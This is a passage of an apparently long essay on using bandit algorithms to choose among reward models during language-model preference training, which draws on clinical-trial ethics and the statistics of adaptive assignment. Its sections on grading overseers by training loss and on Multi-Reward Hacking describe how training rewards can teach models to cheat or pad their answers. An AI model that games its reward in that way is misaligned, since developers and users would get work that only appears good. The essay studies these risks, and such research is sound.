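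The online part runs during training, starting with the offline weights as its initial belief. For each new pair, BayesianRouter uses Thompson sampling: it draws a set of weights for each reward model and chooses the model with the highest predicted grade. After training on the batch, it updates its beliefs about the reward models it used. The grade again depends on the training loss, now relative to the batch average.

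Wu and Lu set the variance of the initial belief to 0.02 when they used the offline weights. Without those weights, they set it to 1, so the early draws varied much more. A developer with good labelled data therefore explores less from the start.

Joining the two parts is awkward because the offline weights predict whether a reward model will be right, while the online grades measure training loss. Wu and Lu argue that these measures play closely related roles, but a reward model can do well on one and badly on the other.

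### The price of choosing at random

Wu and Lu trained a Llama 3 model with each method. The first two columns below show win rates against the model before this training, with GPT-4 judging, so 50 means no improvement. The last two show accuracy on mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.00 | 50.00 | 67.63 | 54.29 |
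| Random choice for each pair | 58.39 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter, online part only | 60.99 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter, offline part only | 61.61 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| Best fixed reward model | 61.86 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

The gap between choosing a reward model at random and using the best fixed one is a rough estimate of the performance lost to unguided exploration. On AlpacaEval-2 it is about 3.5 points, or 29% of the improvement that the best reward model produced. If the loss is proportional to the amount of exploration, a developer who chose the reward model at random for a tenth of the pairs would lose about 0.35 points.

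Using worse reward models explains only part of this gap. The four fixed reward models averaged 59.4 on AlpacaEval-2, a point more than random choice, so mixing their labels seems to have done some harm of its own. These four had all done well on a leaderboard, and random choice would do more harm if the pool included a really bad overseer.

LASeR and the online part of BayesianRouter both started with no information about the reward models. On AlpacaEval-2, both did better than random choice and better than the average fixed reward model, though LASeR fell slightly below that average on MMLU. Neither matched the best fixed reward model on any test in the table. A developer doesn't know in advance which reward model is best, but labelled data would have revealed it here. The reward model that did best on AlpacaEval-2, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, was also the most accurate of the four on both sets of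 human-labelled pairs that Wu and Lu used for testing. A developer who used those labels to choose a reward model would have got a better chat model than one who explored from scratch.

Nguyen and colleagues found that LASeR beat every fixed reward model, while Wu and Lu found that it did not. The two papers used different reward models and versions of Llama 3, and researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. A comparison from a third group would be useful.

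### How much the exploration adds

During normal training, nobody knows whether the chosen reward model labelled a pair correctly. Wu and Lu therefore ran a replay test on 2,939 pairs with human labels. BayesianRouter chose a reward model for each pair as usual, and they checked that model's label against the human one. They had left out pairs that all four reward models got wrong, so a perfect chooser would have scored 100%.

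Choosing the overseer at random gave the right label 84.48% of the time. BayesianRouter reached 85.68% with only its online part, 87.92% with only its offline part, and 88.23% with both. Compared with random choice, learning online from scratch labeled about 35 more pairs correctly, and the offline part alone labeled about 101 more. Adding online learning to the offline part gave only nine more correct labels. If the two versions disagreed on 80 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about nine.

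The test suggests that exploration adds little once a developer has good labelled data, but the test probably understates the benefit. BayesianRouter had only about 46 batches of 64 pairs to learn from, while the main run for the chat tests had about 1,250 batches. The replayed answers also came from an existing dataset, whereas in a real run the model's answers change as it learns, and the online part exists mainly to keep up with that change.

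In the full run, adding the online part raised the AlpacaEval-2 score by 1.6 points, and the other three scores in the table rose too. These gains may be real, but Wu and Lu did not report how much results varied between runs. In the replay test, the model trained with nine more correct labels scored 0.9 points higher on AlpacaEval-2, which is a surprisingly large effect for nine labels. A win rate measured on AlpacaEval-2's 805 prompts can be off by more than a point through chance.

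### Why a low training loss can mislead

The main weakness of both methods is the grade. In direct preference optimization, the loss on one pair is

ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m measures how far training has moved the model towards the answer that the overseer prefers and away from the other. Suppose the model leans towards answer X by 1. If the overseer also prefers X, the loss is 0.31. If it prefers Y, the loss is 1.31. When Y is really the better answer, the overseer that corrects the model earns a lower grade than the one that repeats its mistake.

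LASeR calculates the loss after the model has trained on the batch, so the grade also reflects how easily the model learned the labels. This doesn't remove the problem, because one batch changes a model only slightly and some bad habits are very easy to learn. For example, an overseer that always prefers the longer answer gives perfectly consistent labels. On reasoning tasks, LASeR adds a second term to the loss that is low when the overseer prefers answers the model was already likely to write, which favours agreement even more.

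In effect, the grade uses the model in training as the reference judge. Suppose the model prefers the better answer on 60% of pairs. An overseer that is right 80% of the time, with mistakes independent of the model's, will agree with the model on 56% of pairs, and one that is right 70% of the time will agree on 54%. A ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a two-point difference in agreement, as it would with any reference judge that is right 60% of the time. An overseer that always agreed with the model would get the best grade, even though it would be right only 60% of the time.

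This could also reinforce itself. If the model has started to pad its answers, an overseer that rates padded answers higher will produce a lower loss, so it will label more of the later batches and teach the model to pad more. Neither paper tested for this feedback loop or reports one.

Nguyen and colleagues have a reasonable defence. Their model had some training before LASeR began, and on a set of labelled pairs it usually gave the better answer a slightly higher probability. As long as the model is right more often than wrong, agreement with it is some evidence that a judgement is right. They also tried a grade that used the correct answers to the reasoning questions, and the average fell from 76.3% to 73.9%, lower than when the overseer was chosen at random. They do not explain why. One possibility is that the alternative grade compared the correctness of the two answers in a pair, which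 gives no information when both are right or both are wrong.

Wu and Lu's experiments with other grades also give the loss some support. In one version, all four reward models labelled each pair, and the chosen one earned a 1 if its loss was no higher than the average of the four and a 0 otherwise. Because a pair has only two possible labels, if all four losses are calculated with the same model, the grade is 1 whenever the chosen reward model's label matches that model's preference or all four labels agree. Yet this grade raised label accuracy in the replay test from 85.68% to 87.72% without any offline data. Agreement with the model was evidently a decent guide to accuracy in that test. The model had been learning from mostly correct labels, so its own preferences were probably mostly correct too. This version also has to call every reward model on every pair, so it loses the saving in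 labels that the bandit was meant to provide.

The grade is least trustworthy when the model is often wrong, which is also when a developer most needs a good overseer to correct it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that LASeR may wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the one being trained. A developer could avoid the problem by having an independent reference judge check a small sample from every batch, though the judge's time would then limit how fast the bandit could learn.

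### Early lock-in

A bandit can also settle on one overseer before it has learned enough about the others. Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often collapsed to a single reward model after a few batches. They think this probably happened because LinUCB had few results from each reward model and the batches looked much alike.

For example, suppose again that all batches are alike and α is 0.5. The better of two reward models earns 0.6 per batch on average but has an unlucky start, with a total of 0.8 in its first three uses. Its result is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. The other earns 0.5 on every batch, so its result never falls below 0.5, however often LinUCB uses it. The better model's result changes only when LinUCB uses that model, so it stays at 0.45 and LinUCB never goes back to it. Many other bandit algorithms avoid this by slowly raising the bonus of an option they have not used for a while.

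Without the bonus, the problem would be worse. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026), a paper on choosing a language model for each task, points out that an estimate alone favours the models used most so far and may discard a capable model that has been tried only a few times.

Thompson sampling makes lock-in less likely because it picks at random. After an unlucky start, the better reward model might have only a 2% chance of labelling any given pair, but with 64 pairs in a batch it would still label about one per batch, and its results would gradually correct the mistake. Exp3 also reserves a fixed share of its picks for choosing among all the reward models with equal probability. If that share is 10% and there are four reward models, each always has at least a 2.5% chance. This permanent exploration did no visible harm in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, where Exp3 did as well as LinUCB.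 A burn-in, an opening period in which every overseer gets the same number of batches, also protects against a few unlucky early results.

Lock-in is harder to avoid when an overseer's value changes during training, because a choice that was right early on may be wrong later. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to choose among reward schemes while two models train together, one solving problems and the other checking the solutions. Because each scheme's value depends on the stage of training, the method gives recent results more weight than old ones. Unlucky early results therefore lose influence over time, but the method has to keep exploring for as long as training lasts.

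### AI judges and human raters

Most recent work on combining human and AI labels does not try to learn which overseer is better. *HyPAC* (2026) divides labelling between people, a slower AI model that reasons before answering and a faster one that does not, and assumes that people label best and the faster model worst. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send a pair of responses to an expensive AI judge only when a cheap reward model is uncertain about it. This worked better than calling the judge at random for the same cost, but the researchers assumed that the judge was better. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) chooses which comparisons should get scarce human labels and leaves the rest to AI, aiming to represent different groups of people fairly. These methods use the weaker overseer to save money, so they need no exploration.

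The choice of AI judge can matter a great deal. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with five AI judges, all using the same scoring instructions. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on a test of medical answers, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The difference between the best and worst judge was about as large as the gain from training with the worst. Training with one judge, gpt-oss-120b, made the model's answers so long that 97% of them reached a 4,000-character limit. With answers cut off at that limit, the model scored lower than before training.

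Averaging two judges' scores produced a model that was better than the one trained with one judge alone and worse than the one trained with the other alone. When the researchers also ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, the model was slightly better than with any single judge. Their best method, which also gave more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364. A developer who can run two judges on every answer may therefore do better by combining them than by working out which to keep. In Wu and Lu's tests, however, a similar method that gave less weight to disputed pairs scored 61.74 on AlpacaEval-2, just below the best fixed reward model, and it needed labels from all four reward models.

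Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, consider training with several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short ones, when nobody has said which to trust. To choose one, they train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps. They then measure how far each copy has moved from the original by checking how much more likely the copy is than the original to write the copy's answers. They trust the reward that moved its copy least, discard the copies and start the main run from the original model. In that run, the other rewards count only when an answer also satisfies the trusted one.

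The method is based on the idea that cheating usually involves behaviour the original model almost never showed, such as writing a program that exits at once, so a reward that teaches cheating changes the model a lot. The method picked the correctness reward in every setting the researchers tested. With a brevity reward added, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method solved 58% of mathematics problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22% when the researchers summed the two rewards and 63% with the correctness reward alone.

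But this test has a bias similar to that of the training loss, because it favours an overseer that changes the model little. An overseer that gave every answer the same score would not change the model at all, so the test would choose it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants. Their test looks most useful for rejecting a reward that teaches cheating, and least useful for choosing between two honest overseers when one has more to teach.

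### Evidence on safety

No one has tested whether models trained with LASeR or BayesianRouter are safe. Nguyen and colleagues list safety among the things LASeR does not address, and Wu and Lu tested models trained with BayesianRouter only on chat and reasoning. Li and colleagues came closer by measuring whether training led models to cheat, but they had deliberately added the rewards that encouraged cheating.

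Other work checks overseers' labels on safety questions without training a model. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small labelled sample to decide which AI judges to call and when further judges would add too little. On JailbreakBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, the method was right 85.3% of the time with an average of 2.3 judges, compared with 84.1% for all seven judges together and 83.5% for the best single judge. A method like this could choose overseers before training, but better labels may not produce a safer model.

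An average grade is also a poor way to choose an overseer for safety, because dangerous prompts are usually rare. Suppose 2% of pairs concern safety. One overseer is right on 85% of ordinary pairs and 95% of safety pairs, while another is right on 88% of ordinary pairs and only 50% of safety pairs. The second is more accurate overall (87.2% against 85.2%), so a bandit graded on accuracy would learn to choose it. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a similar result for a combination of AI judges fitted to the preferences of simulated people. The harmlessness judge had very little influence on the combined output, which the paper calls concerning for safety-critical uses.

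A method that uses the content of each pair to choose a reward model can reduce this problem, because it can learn to treat safety pairs differently. In Wu and Lu's test, the reward models chosen by BayesianRouter's offline part labeled 96.2% of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 92.8% for random choice. But one of the four reward models would have labeled 97.6% correctly if it had been used for every safety pair. A developer could send all the safety pairs to that reward model and let the bandit explore on the rest.

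## Whose uncertainty justifies assigning the option believed worse

Trying a reward model that looks worse, as a bandit algorithm sometimes does, risks leaving the developer with a somewhat worse chat model, but a patient may die when doctors try a treatment that looks worse. Doctors, statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about when trying such a treatment is permissible. Much of the argument is about whose uncertainty matters, because one doctor may be nearly sure that a treatment is better while equally competent colleagues are nearly sure that it is worse.

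### The objection from patient welfare

The objection starts from a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available care. A doctor who believes that treatment B is worse than treatment A breaks this duty by giving a patient B, or by tossing a coin that may select B. Any benefit to future patients does not change this, because the doctor owes the duty to the patient being treated now.

One response is to accept this and randomize only when the doctor has no preference, a state Charles Fried called equipoise in 1974. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that this standard would rule out most trials because it requires an exact balance of evidence, counting even gut feelings. The early results that make a trial worth running usually upset that balance before the first patient enrolls.

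Even a doctor who starts with no preference between two treatments will form one after the first results. Suppose a doctor who knows nothing about either treatment sees one patient recover on A and another die on B. The method Thompson proposed in 1933 then gives an 83% chance that A is better. Freedman points out that the last pair of patients in a trial adds no more evidence than the first. A doctor who would feel uneasy about enrolling patients near the end should therefore feel uneasy almost from the start.

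A committee could hide the results from the doctors to keep them undecided, but Freedman compared this to not calling the laboratory for a patient's test results. Other writers proposed weakening the duty. Paul Meier thought most people would give up a modest benefit so that medicine could learn something, and Don Marquis wondered whether research needed an ethics that could justify conscripting patients. Freedman called such proposals "frank counsels of desperation". He doubted that enough very ill people would volunteer for worse care, or that their doctors would offer it.

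### Disagreement among experts

Freedman's own answer is to keep the duty but change what counts as the best available care. Doctors earn their licences by mastering knowledge that the profession has tested, and courts judge malpractice by comparing a doctor with competent colleagues, so one doctor's hunch doesn't set the standard of care. If informed, competent doctors disagree about A and B, then both treatments are good medicine, even if an individual doctor prefers one.

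Freedman calls this disagreement clinical equipoise. It permits a trial if the disagreement exists or is about to arise when the trial starts, and if the trial can produce evidence strong enough to settle it. Doctors can then enrol patients even if they firmly prefer A and would choose it for their own families, but they may have to tell patients this and explain that colleagues disagree. The trial can continue after early results favour A, but it should stop once no open-minded expert who saw the results would still choose B.

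But the patient may have come to this doctor for the doctor's own judgment. Freedman replies that whether a patient's doctor prefers A or B is largely chance, and that patients who trust their own doctor over the profession can decline to take part. This shows that a patient assigned to B gets competent care, but not that the doctor is giving the care they believe is best, so Freedman has in effect replaced the original duty with a weaker one.

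It is also unclear how much disagreement is enough. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, imagine plotting every expert's confidence that A is better, from 0% to 100%. Clinical equipoise requires at least a "reasonable minority" of experts on each side of 50%. If 95 experts out of 100 favour A, someone still has to decide whether the other five count as a reasonable minority.

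London and colleagues add that a trial can be fair to patients and still not be worth running. If every expert is close to 50% because good evidence shows that the treatments are equivalent, they will learn little from a trial. If opinions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the experts may be relying on different theories of the disease, and laboratory work or small early studies may be more useful than a large trial. The case for a trial is much stronger when the experts form two camps, because its results could persuade one camp to change its practice.

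### Whether adaptive trials are fairer to patients

Supporters of response-adaptive randomization argue that it reduces the conflict between treating patients and learning from them. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* traces the idea to Thompson's worry about sacrificing patients to the inferior treatment. It also quotes Meurer and colleagues, who say that such trials offer participants "a greater chance of receiving superior treatments". If treatment A is ahead, a patient with nine-to-one odds of receiving it seems better off than one assigned by coin toss.

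Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, argue that this advantage does not hold in two-arm trials or in early-phase research. Scott Saxman made the more basic objection that the trial loses equipoise as soon as the odds of assignment change. The researchers change the odds because they think A is doing better, and then knowingly give some patients B.

Sim (2019) develops this objection in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. If the evidence against B is strong enough to lower the chance of assigning it, it is hard to see why any patient should still get B. Supporters can answer that most patients will get A, but that defends the trial by its total benefit, which does not help the patient who gets B. Sim concludes that the method does not protect individual patients as its supporters claim.

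Adaptive trials may not produce more total benefit either, because they often need more patients. Suppose a trial with equal randomization needs 100 patients, so 50 get the worse treatment. If an adaptive trial needs 160 patients to be equally reliable and gives 35% of them the worse treatment, 56 patients get it. With equal randomization, the 60 extra patients could have had the better treatment after the trial ended.

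Sim also finds adaptive trials unfair to both early and late participants. The first patients get little or no benefit from the adaptive method because there are no results yet to guide it. Some of the last patients get a treatment despite a great deal of evidence that it is worse. Patients who understood this might wait for better odds, but someone has to enroll first, and the sickest cannot wait. Christopher Palmer replied that treating tomorrow's patients better than today's is what medical progress means. Sim answers that in a trial, the researchers create the difference between early and late patients and have to justify it.

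Equal randomization seems open to a worse complaint, since it gives half the patients the treatment that is doing worse until the trial ends. Sim replies that early trends are not yet convincing evidence, and that a planned review can stop the trial when they become convincing. But trends too weak to make equal randomization wrong are also too weak to make two-to-one odds wrong. Sim accepts that the objection works only against people who think early results disturb equipoise, and that many of the problems disappear if equipoise depends on the expert community.

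### London's defence of changing odds

London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, takes the community view and asks whether adaptive trials can satisfy it. He reconstructs the dispute from five principles:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Social value | Research must be likely to lead to better treatments or better practice. |
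| Concern for welfare | Nobody may knowingly give a person a treatment that is known or credibly believed to be worse than another available one. |
| No impermissible gambles | If it would be wrong to give someone a treatment outright, it is wrong to give them any chance of being assigned to it. |
| Equal regard | Researchers may not show less concern for some participants in order to advance science or help other people. |
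| Rational expectation | If one trial design gives a participant a better chance of the superior treatment, it is rational for them to prefer that design. |

Critics say that adaptive trials can satisfy the last principle only by breaking others. They argue that once the odds favour A, the researchers consider B worse, so giving anyone even a 20% chance of B shows too little concern for their welfare. They also object that early participants bear more of the risk than late ones, which violates equal regard.

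London thinks the critics are wrong to treat the trial's odds as the beliefs of a single agent and to assume that equipoise means those beliefs are evenly balanced. He proposes thinking of the trial as an idealized health system in which expert doctors favour different treatments. The odds represent a patient's chance of meeting a doctor who favours each treatment.

Suppose 50 doctors favour A and 50 favour B, and patients see one of them at random. After the first results, 20 of B's supporters switch to A, while the other 30 want more evidence. A patient now has a 70% chance of getting A and a 30% chance of getting B, and whichever they get, an informed expert thinks it is best for them. If the trial stopped then, the 30 doctors would keep prescribing B and nobody would learn from the results. Continuing the trial lets them learn, and as more of them switch, later patients are more likely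 to get the better treatment.

An opponent could average all the doctors' opinions and say that the average now favours A, which brings back the single agent. London replies that such an average can change in ways no doctor's opinion would. Suppose one doctor is 90% sure that A is better and 90% sure that it is hot in Beijing, another is 10% sure of each, and both consider the two claims unrelated. The average gives A a 50% chance of being better, but this rises to 82% on the news that Beijing is hot, because the doctor who thought heat more likely now gets more weight. London adds that doctors whose views all moved together would be more likely to settle on a wrong answer after a chance result.

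London's argument shows that unequal odds are not wrong in themselves. Sim points out that it gives less reason to change the odds during a trial, since patients assigned at fixed odds would also get a treatment that some experts recommend. London's model also works only if the odds change about as fast as informed doctors would change their minds. In an actual trial, a formula sets the odds and may change them much faster.

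### The ECMO trials

Three trials of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns caused difficulties for all these positions. ECMO uses a modified heart-lung machine to add oxygen to a baby's blood while the lungs rest. By the early 1980s, doctors had used it on dying babies with impressive results. In an earlier series, 28 of 40 babies weighing more than 2 kilograms survived.

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, reported the first randomized trial of ECMO in newborns, run at the University of Michigan. They expected about 90% of babies to survive with ECMO and 10% with conventional treatment. They felt compelled to randomize but were reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the babies, so they used an adaptive method.

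The method works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The ball drawn for each baby goes back in. If a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, the researchers add an ECMO ball. In the opposite cases they add a conventional one. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second had a one in three chance of conventional treatment, got it and died. The odds were now three to one for ECMO, and the next eight babies all got it and survived. Randomization then stopped, as planned, and two more babies got ECMO and survived. All 11 ECMO babies lived to leave hospital, though three died later.

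Many doctors did not find one control patient convincing, and a second trial followed at Harvard. In his lecture *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Truog, a Harvard doctor and ethicist, says that the newborn specialists there opposed ECMO, while the surgeons and anaesthetists on another floor favoured it. Probably none of them was undecided, but as a group they fitted Freedman's description of clinical equipoise.

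*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (1989) reports that the Harvard trial gave each baby equal odds of receiving ECMO or conventional treatment until four babies in one arm had died. By then, 4 of 10 babies on conventional treatment had died, and all 9 on ECMO had survived. The next 20 babies got ECMO, and 19 survived. In *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989), James Ware, the trial's statistician, concluded that ECMO improved survival.

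Royall (1989), in *Comment*, replied that no baby should have been randomized to conventional treatment. Ware had calculated that after 19 babies there was only about a 1% chance that ECMO was the worse treatment, which made further randomization hard to defend. Royall applied the same calculation to the ten babies randomized in Michigan and also got 1%. He argued that, by Ware's own reasoning, randomizing even the first Harvard baby was hard to defend.

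But the Harvard trial also showed that earlier estimates of the death rate under conventional treatment had been much too high. The researchers had selected babies who they thought had an 85% chance of dying, but only four of the ten given conventional treatment died. If the true survival rate had been 15%, the chance of six or more surviving would have been about 1 in 700. Royall had suggested comparing ECMO babies partly with past patients, which would probably have exaggerated ECMO's benefit.

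British doctors still disagreed, so a third trial enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The organizers stopped early on the advice of an independent committee that had seen the results. If the conventional group had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 24 more of its babies would have lived.

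A doctor who followed the original duty and shared the Michigan researchers' belief would have given every baby ECMO. That would have protected the babies in that hospital, but doctors elsewhere were unconvinced and would have continued with conventional treatment. Freedman's standard permits the Harvard and British trials because experts really did disagree. It also allows babies to keep being assigned to the losing treatment for as long as enough competent doctors remain hard to persuade. The Michigan trial may not meet his second condition, because a trial likely to produce very few control patients was unlikely to settle the disagreement.

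The Michigan trial does not fit London's model well either. After ten babies, the urn's odds were eleven to one for ECMO, while doctors outside Michigan were still divided years later. The trial gave 11 of its 12 babies the better treatment, as supporters of adaptive methods want. But its results persuaded too few people, and 102 babies in the two later trials were assigned to conventional care. A less lopsided first trial might have prevented some of those assignments. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* notes that opponents still use the trial as an argument against adaptive randomization.

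### What the parents knew

The researchers in both American trials asked for consent only after randomization, and only from parents whose babies had been assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues thought asking distraught parents to accept a random choice would confuse them and could leave them feeling guilty if the baby died. Truog recounts that defenders of this approach at Harvard also said the control babies were not really research subjects, because they were getting ordinary care.

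Royall called the decision a grave error. The parents of a critically ill baby were not told that the same hospital had a promising alternative, or that their baby had been denied it by chance. He accepted that many parents might have refused if they had known, which would have made the trial impossible, but he did not think this justified keeping the information from them. The federal office that protects research subjects later reprimanded the hospital.

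Telling patients more does not guarantee that they will understand. Sim points out that many people in ordinary trials already believe doctors have chosen a treatment to suit them personally. Changing the odds of assignment during the trial may strengthen that belief, since patients hear that they are more likely to get the treatment that is doing better. The researchers would also have to keep updating what they tell patients, including those already enrolled.

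### Who bears the cost in training

A doctor who assigns a patient to B exposes the patient to it at once, but a developer who tests overseer B can go back to a saved copy before anyone outside uses the model. The developer then bears nearly all the burden and needs nobody else's consent, as long as the model does no harm during internal testing.

If the developer releases the model, its users may bear some of the harm. The welfare objection applies less directly to them than to patients, because a developer has not usually promised every user the best model it could make. Companies openly sell cheaper models alongside better ones. But London bases equipoise on equal regard for people, which does not depend on anyone being a doctor. A developer who suspected that B had taught a model to give dangerous medical advice, and released it to find out, would show less concern for those users in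 order to learn something.

Some of the people at risk may never have used the model. Someone whose bank runs insecure code written by a model has had no chance to accept or refuse the risk. Users' consent would not cover these people, so a developer cannot rely on it alone to justify a test that could cause this kind of harm.

If a model has interests, weak supervision might also harm it. Nobody knows whether current models have interests, so this is a poor basis for deciding between A and B. The newborns in the ECMO trials could not consent either, but they had parents to decide for them. The closest thing a model has to a guardian is its developer, who is also running the test. Asking the model would not resolve this, because A and B help determine its answer.

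A notice explaining how two overseers shared the training would probably mean little to users. It would be more useful to tell them what might be wrong with the new model and let them keep using the old one. Having that alternative is worth more than only being able to refuse the new model. British parents, for example, could decline to join the ECMO trial, but the country's five ECMO centres had agreed to offer newborns the treatment only within the trial.

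### When outside experts disagree with the developer

The earlier calculations used only the developer's beliefs about B. That is reasonable when the developer bears the loss, but it is a poor basis for exposing other people to risk, because a developer may want B to be good. If B costs a tenth as much as A, for example, the developer can easily remain uncertain about B for longer than the evidence justifies.

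Under Freedman's standard, the decision would depend on what informed experts outside the company think. If they all believe that B will teach the model to cheat, the developer's own uncertainty does not justify a test that could harm other people. If the experts disagree, the developer may test B even if it firmly prefers A. It would expect to learn little itself, but the test could settle the question for others.

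The standard is harder to apply to AI training than to medicine. Outside experts often cannot see the developer's evidence, so the developer would first have to share it. Experts may also disagree because the field knows too little. For instance, the safety researchers in the *TASTE* study at first agreed barely more often than chance. When opinions are that scattered, a developer who wants to use B can almost always find an expert who favours it. In cases like this, London and colleagues suggest doing smaller studies first. For overseers, the developer would have both label the same outputs and would train copies of the model before asking whether expert disagreement justifies a riskier test.

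London's rule against impermissible gambles also needs changing. In a trial that gives each patient a 10% chance of B, about one patient in ten gets B's full effect. If B labels 10% of the batches, the result is a single model that got a tenth of its training from B. Releasing this model might be acceptable even if releasing one trained entirely by B would be wrong, just as a small dose of a drug can be safe when a large one is not. But the developer cannot assume that a tenth of the batches does a tenth of the damage, because in Jose and Stastny's experiments most of the harm came when the model switched to cheating.

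### A stricter or a looser standard than in medicine

One argument for a stricter standard is that a released model can reach millions of people at once. In the British trial, each assignment affected one baby, and the committee could stop the trial as the deaths accumulated. A flaw in a widely used model may affect most of its users before anyone has results to examine. The people affected have usually not agreed to take part, and some would be affected even if they refused to use the model.

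Developers also have alternatives that doctors lack. London argues that researchers should not ask participants for more altruism than the study needs. If training a separate copy of the model would answer the question, even real disagreement among experts does not justify exposing users to a model that B has damaged.

The case for a looser standard is that most tests of overseers put nobody's life at risk and do damage that the developer can largely undo. People who use the model during the test may also use the improved one later, whereas a patient who dies in a trial gains nothing from its results. Requiring an expert panel before a developer tries a new judge for restaurant recommendations would waste time.

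A strict rule for tests could make training less safe. If a developer can switch entirely to B to save money without asking anyone, but needs outside approval to compare B with A, it has a reason to switch without running the comparison. London makes a similar point about medicine, where doctors can keep prescribing a treatment that a halted trial would have shown to be worse. A strict rule also protects whichever overseer the developer already uses, even if nobody has tested it properly. In all three ECMO trials, the established treatment did worse.

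These arguments mostly concern different kinds of test. The developer's own uncertainty is enough when the developer bears the losses and can undo the damage. Where a test could seriously harm other people, there is a good case for requiring disagreement among informed outsiders and evidence that no safer comparison would answer the question. The developer should not decide alone which kind of test it is running, because it has a financial interest in the answer. An independent committee advised the organizers of the British trial on when to stop, and a developer could give a similar group access to its results and the authority to end the test.

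## How adaptive assignment distorts the comparison

A committee that can end a test of overseer B needs to know how well A and B are performing. This is harder to judge when earlier results influence which overseer labels the next batch, as in response-adaptive randomization and bandit algorithms. Chance variation in an overseer's results then affects how much data the developer collects about it, and when. Statisticians have studied the resulting errors mainly in drug trials, and they disagree about whether the errors are serious enough to rule out adaptive assignment.

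### Averages that come out too low

Suppose B's labels pass a reference judge's check on half of all batches, but the developer doesn't know this. They try B on two batches, drop it if both fail, and otherwise give it eight more.

Both batches fail a quarter of the time, which leaves B with a pass rate of 0%. Half the time one of them passes, and B averages five passes out of ten. In the remaining quarter both pass, and B averages six out of ten. B's observed pass rate therefore averages 40%, ten percentage points below its true rate. The average is too low because B gets no more batches after two failures, so later results can dilute early good luck but not the worst early luck.

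For outcomes that are either successes or failures, Robertson and colleagues give the bias as

−Cov(N, p̂) / E(N),

where N is the number of times the arm is used, E(N) is the average of N, and p̂ is the observed success rate. Cov(N, p̂) is the covariance, which measures how strongly N and p̂ rise and fall together. In the example, the developer uses B eight times on average and the covariance is 0.8, so the bias is −0.1. If many developers ran the same test and pooled all their batches, they would get 50%, because the runs that dropped B would contribute few batches. A single developer has only one run.

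The pass rate of an overseer that the developer keeps is biased in the opposite direction. In the runs where the developer keeps B, B's pass rate averages 53%. The MRC Biostatistics Unit, a British research group, points out that an estimate can be accurate on average over all possible trials and still be wrong on average in the trials that end a certain way. It wants researchers to say which of these two averages they are trying to get right.

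One remedy is to give more weight to results that the developer was unlikely to collect. Suppose the developer keeps B with a 10% chance after two failures. If B is kept, each of its eight later results counts ten times. The estimates now average exactly 50%, but two failures followed by four passes in eight would give an estimated pass rate of 400%. More refined versions avoid impossible figures, but a few heavily weighted results can still make the estimate unreliable. If the developer always drops B after two failures, there are no later results to reweight.

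This bias is often small. Robertson and colleagues report that, without early stopping, it tends to be small for the urn method used in the first ECMO trial and for at least one Bayesian method. In 2015 simulations by Thall, Fox and Wathen, most of the bias came from repeatedly comparing the treatments to decide whether to stop the trial early. A developer can avoid the bias when measuring accuracy by having both overseers label a fresh random sample of pairs after the run, but a fresh measurement of B's training value would require more training.

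### False positives

A Type I error is declaring a difference between arms when there is none. Drug trials usually limit its probability to 5% or 2.5%. A standard test compares the observed gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance. If adaptive assignment leaves one arm with very little data, the standard error can be badly wrong.

Suppose A and B both have a true pass rate of 50%. B fails on its first two batches, a one in four chance, and the developer drops it. A passes 49 of its 98 batches. The usual formula estimates the variance of each arm's pass rate as p̂(1 − p̂)/N, which is zero for an arm that has never passed. The 50-point gap is then about ten times its estimated standard error, and two times is normally enough to declare a difference.

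The error can be substantial even with more than two batches. Robertson and colleagues report simulations from a 2018 paper by Villar, Bowden and Wason, in which 100 patients joined a trial in groups of ten. The two treatments were equally good, and the test was meant to give a false positive 5% of the time.

| Assignment method | False positives with stable success rates | False positives when success rates rise by 24 points during the trial |
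|---|---|---|
| Optimal ratio, which aims for few failures without losing power | just over 5% | just over 5% |
| Damped Thompson sampling, which shifts the odds less than Thompson's own method | about 9% | almost 15% |
| Forward-looking bandit, which plans for patients still to come | 5% | almost 25% |

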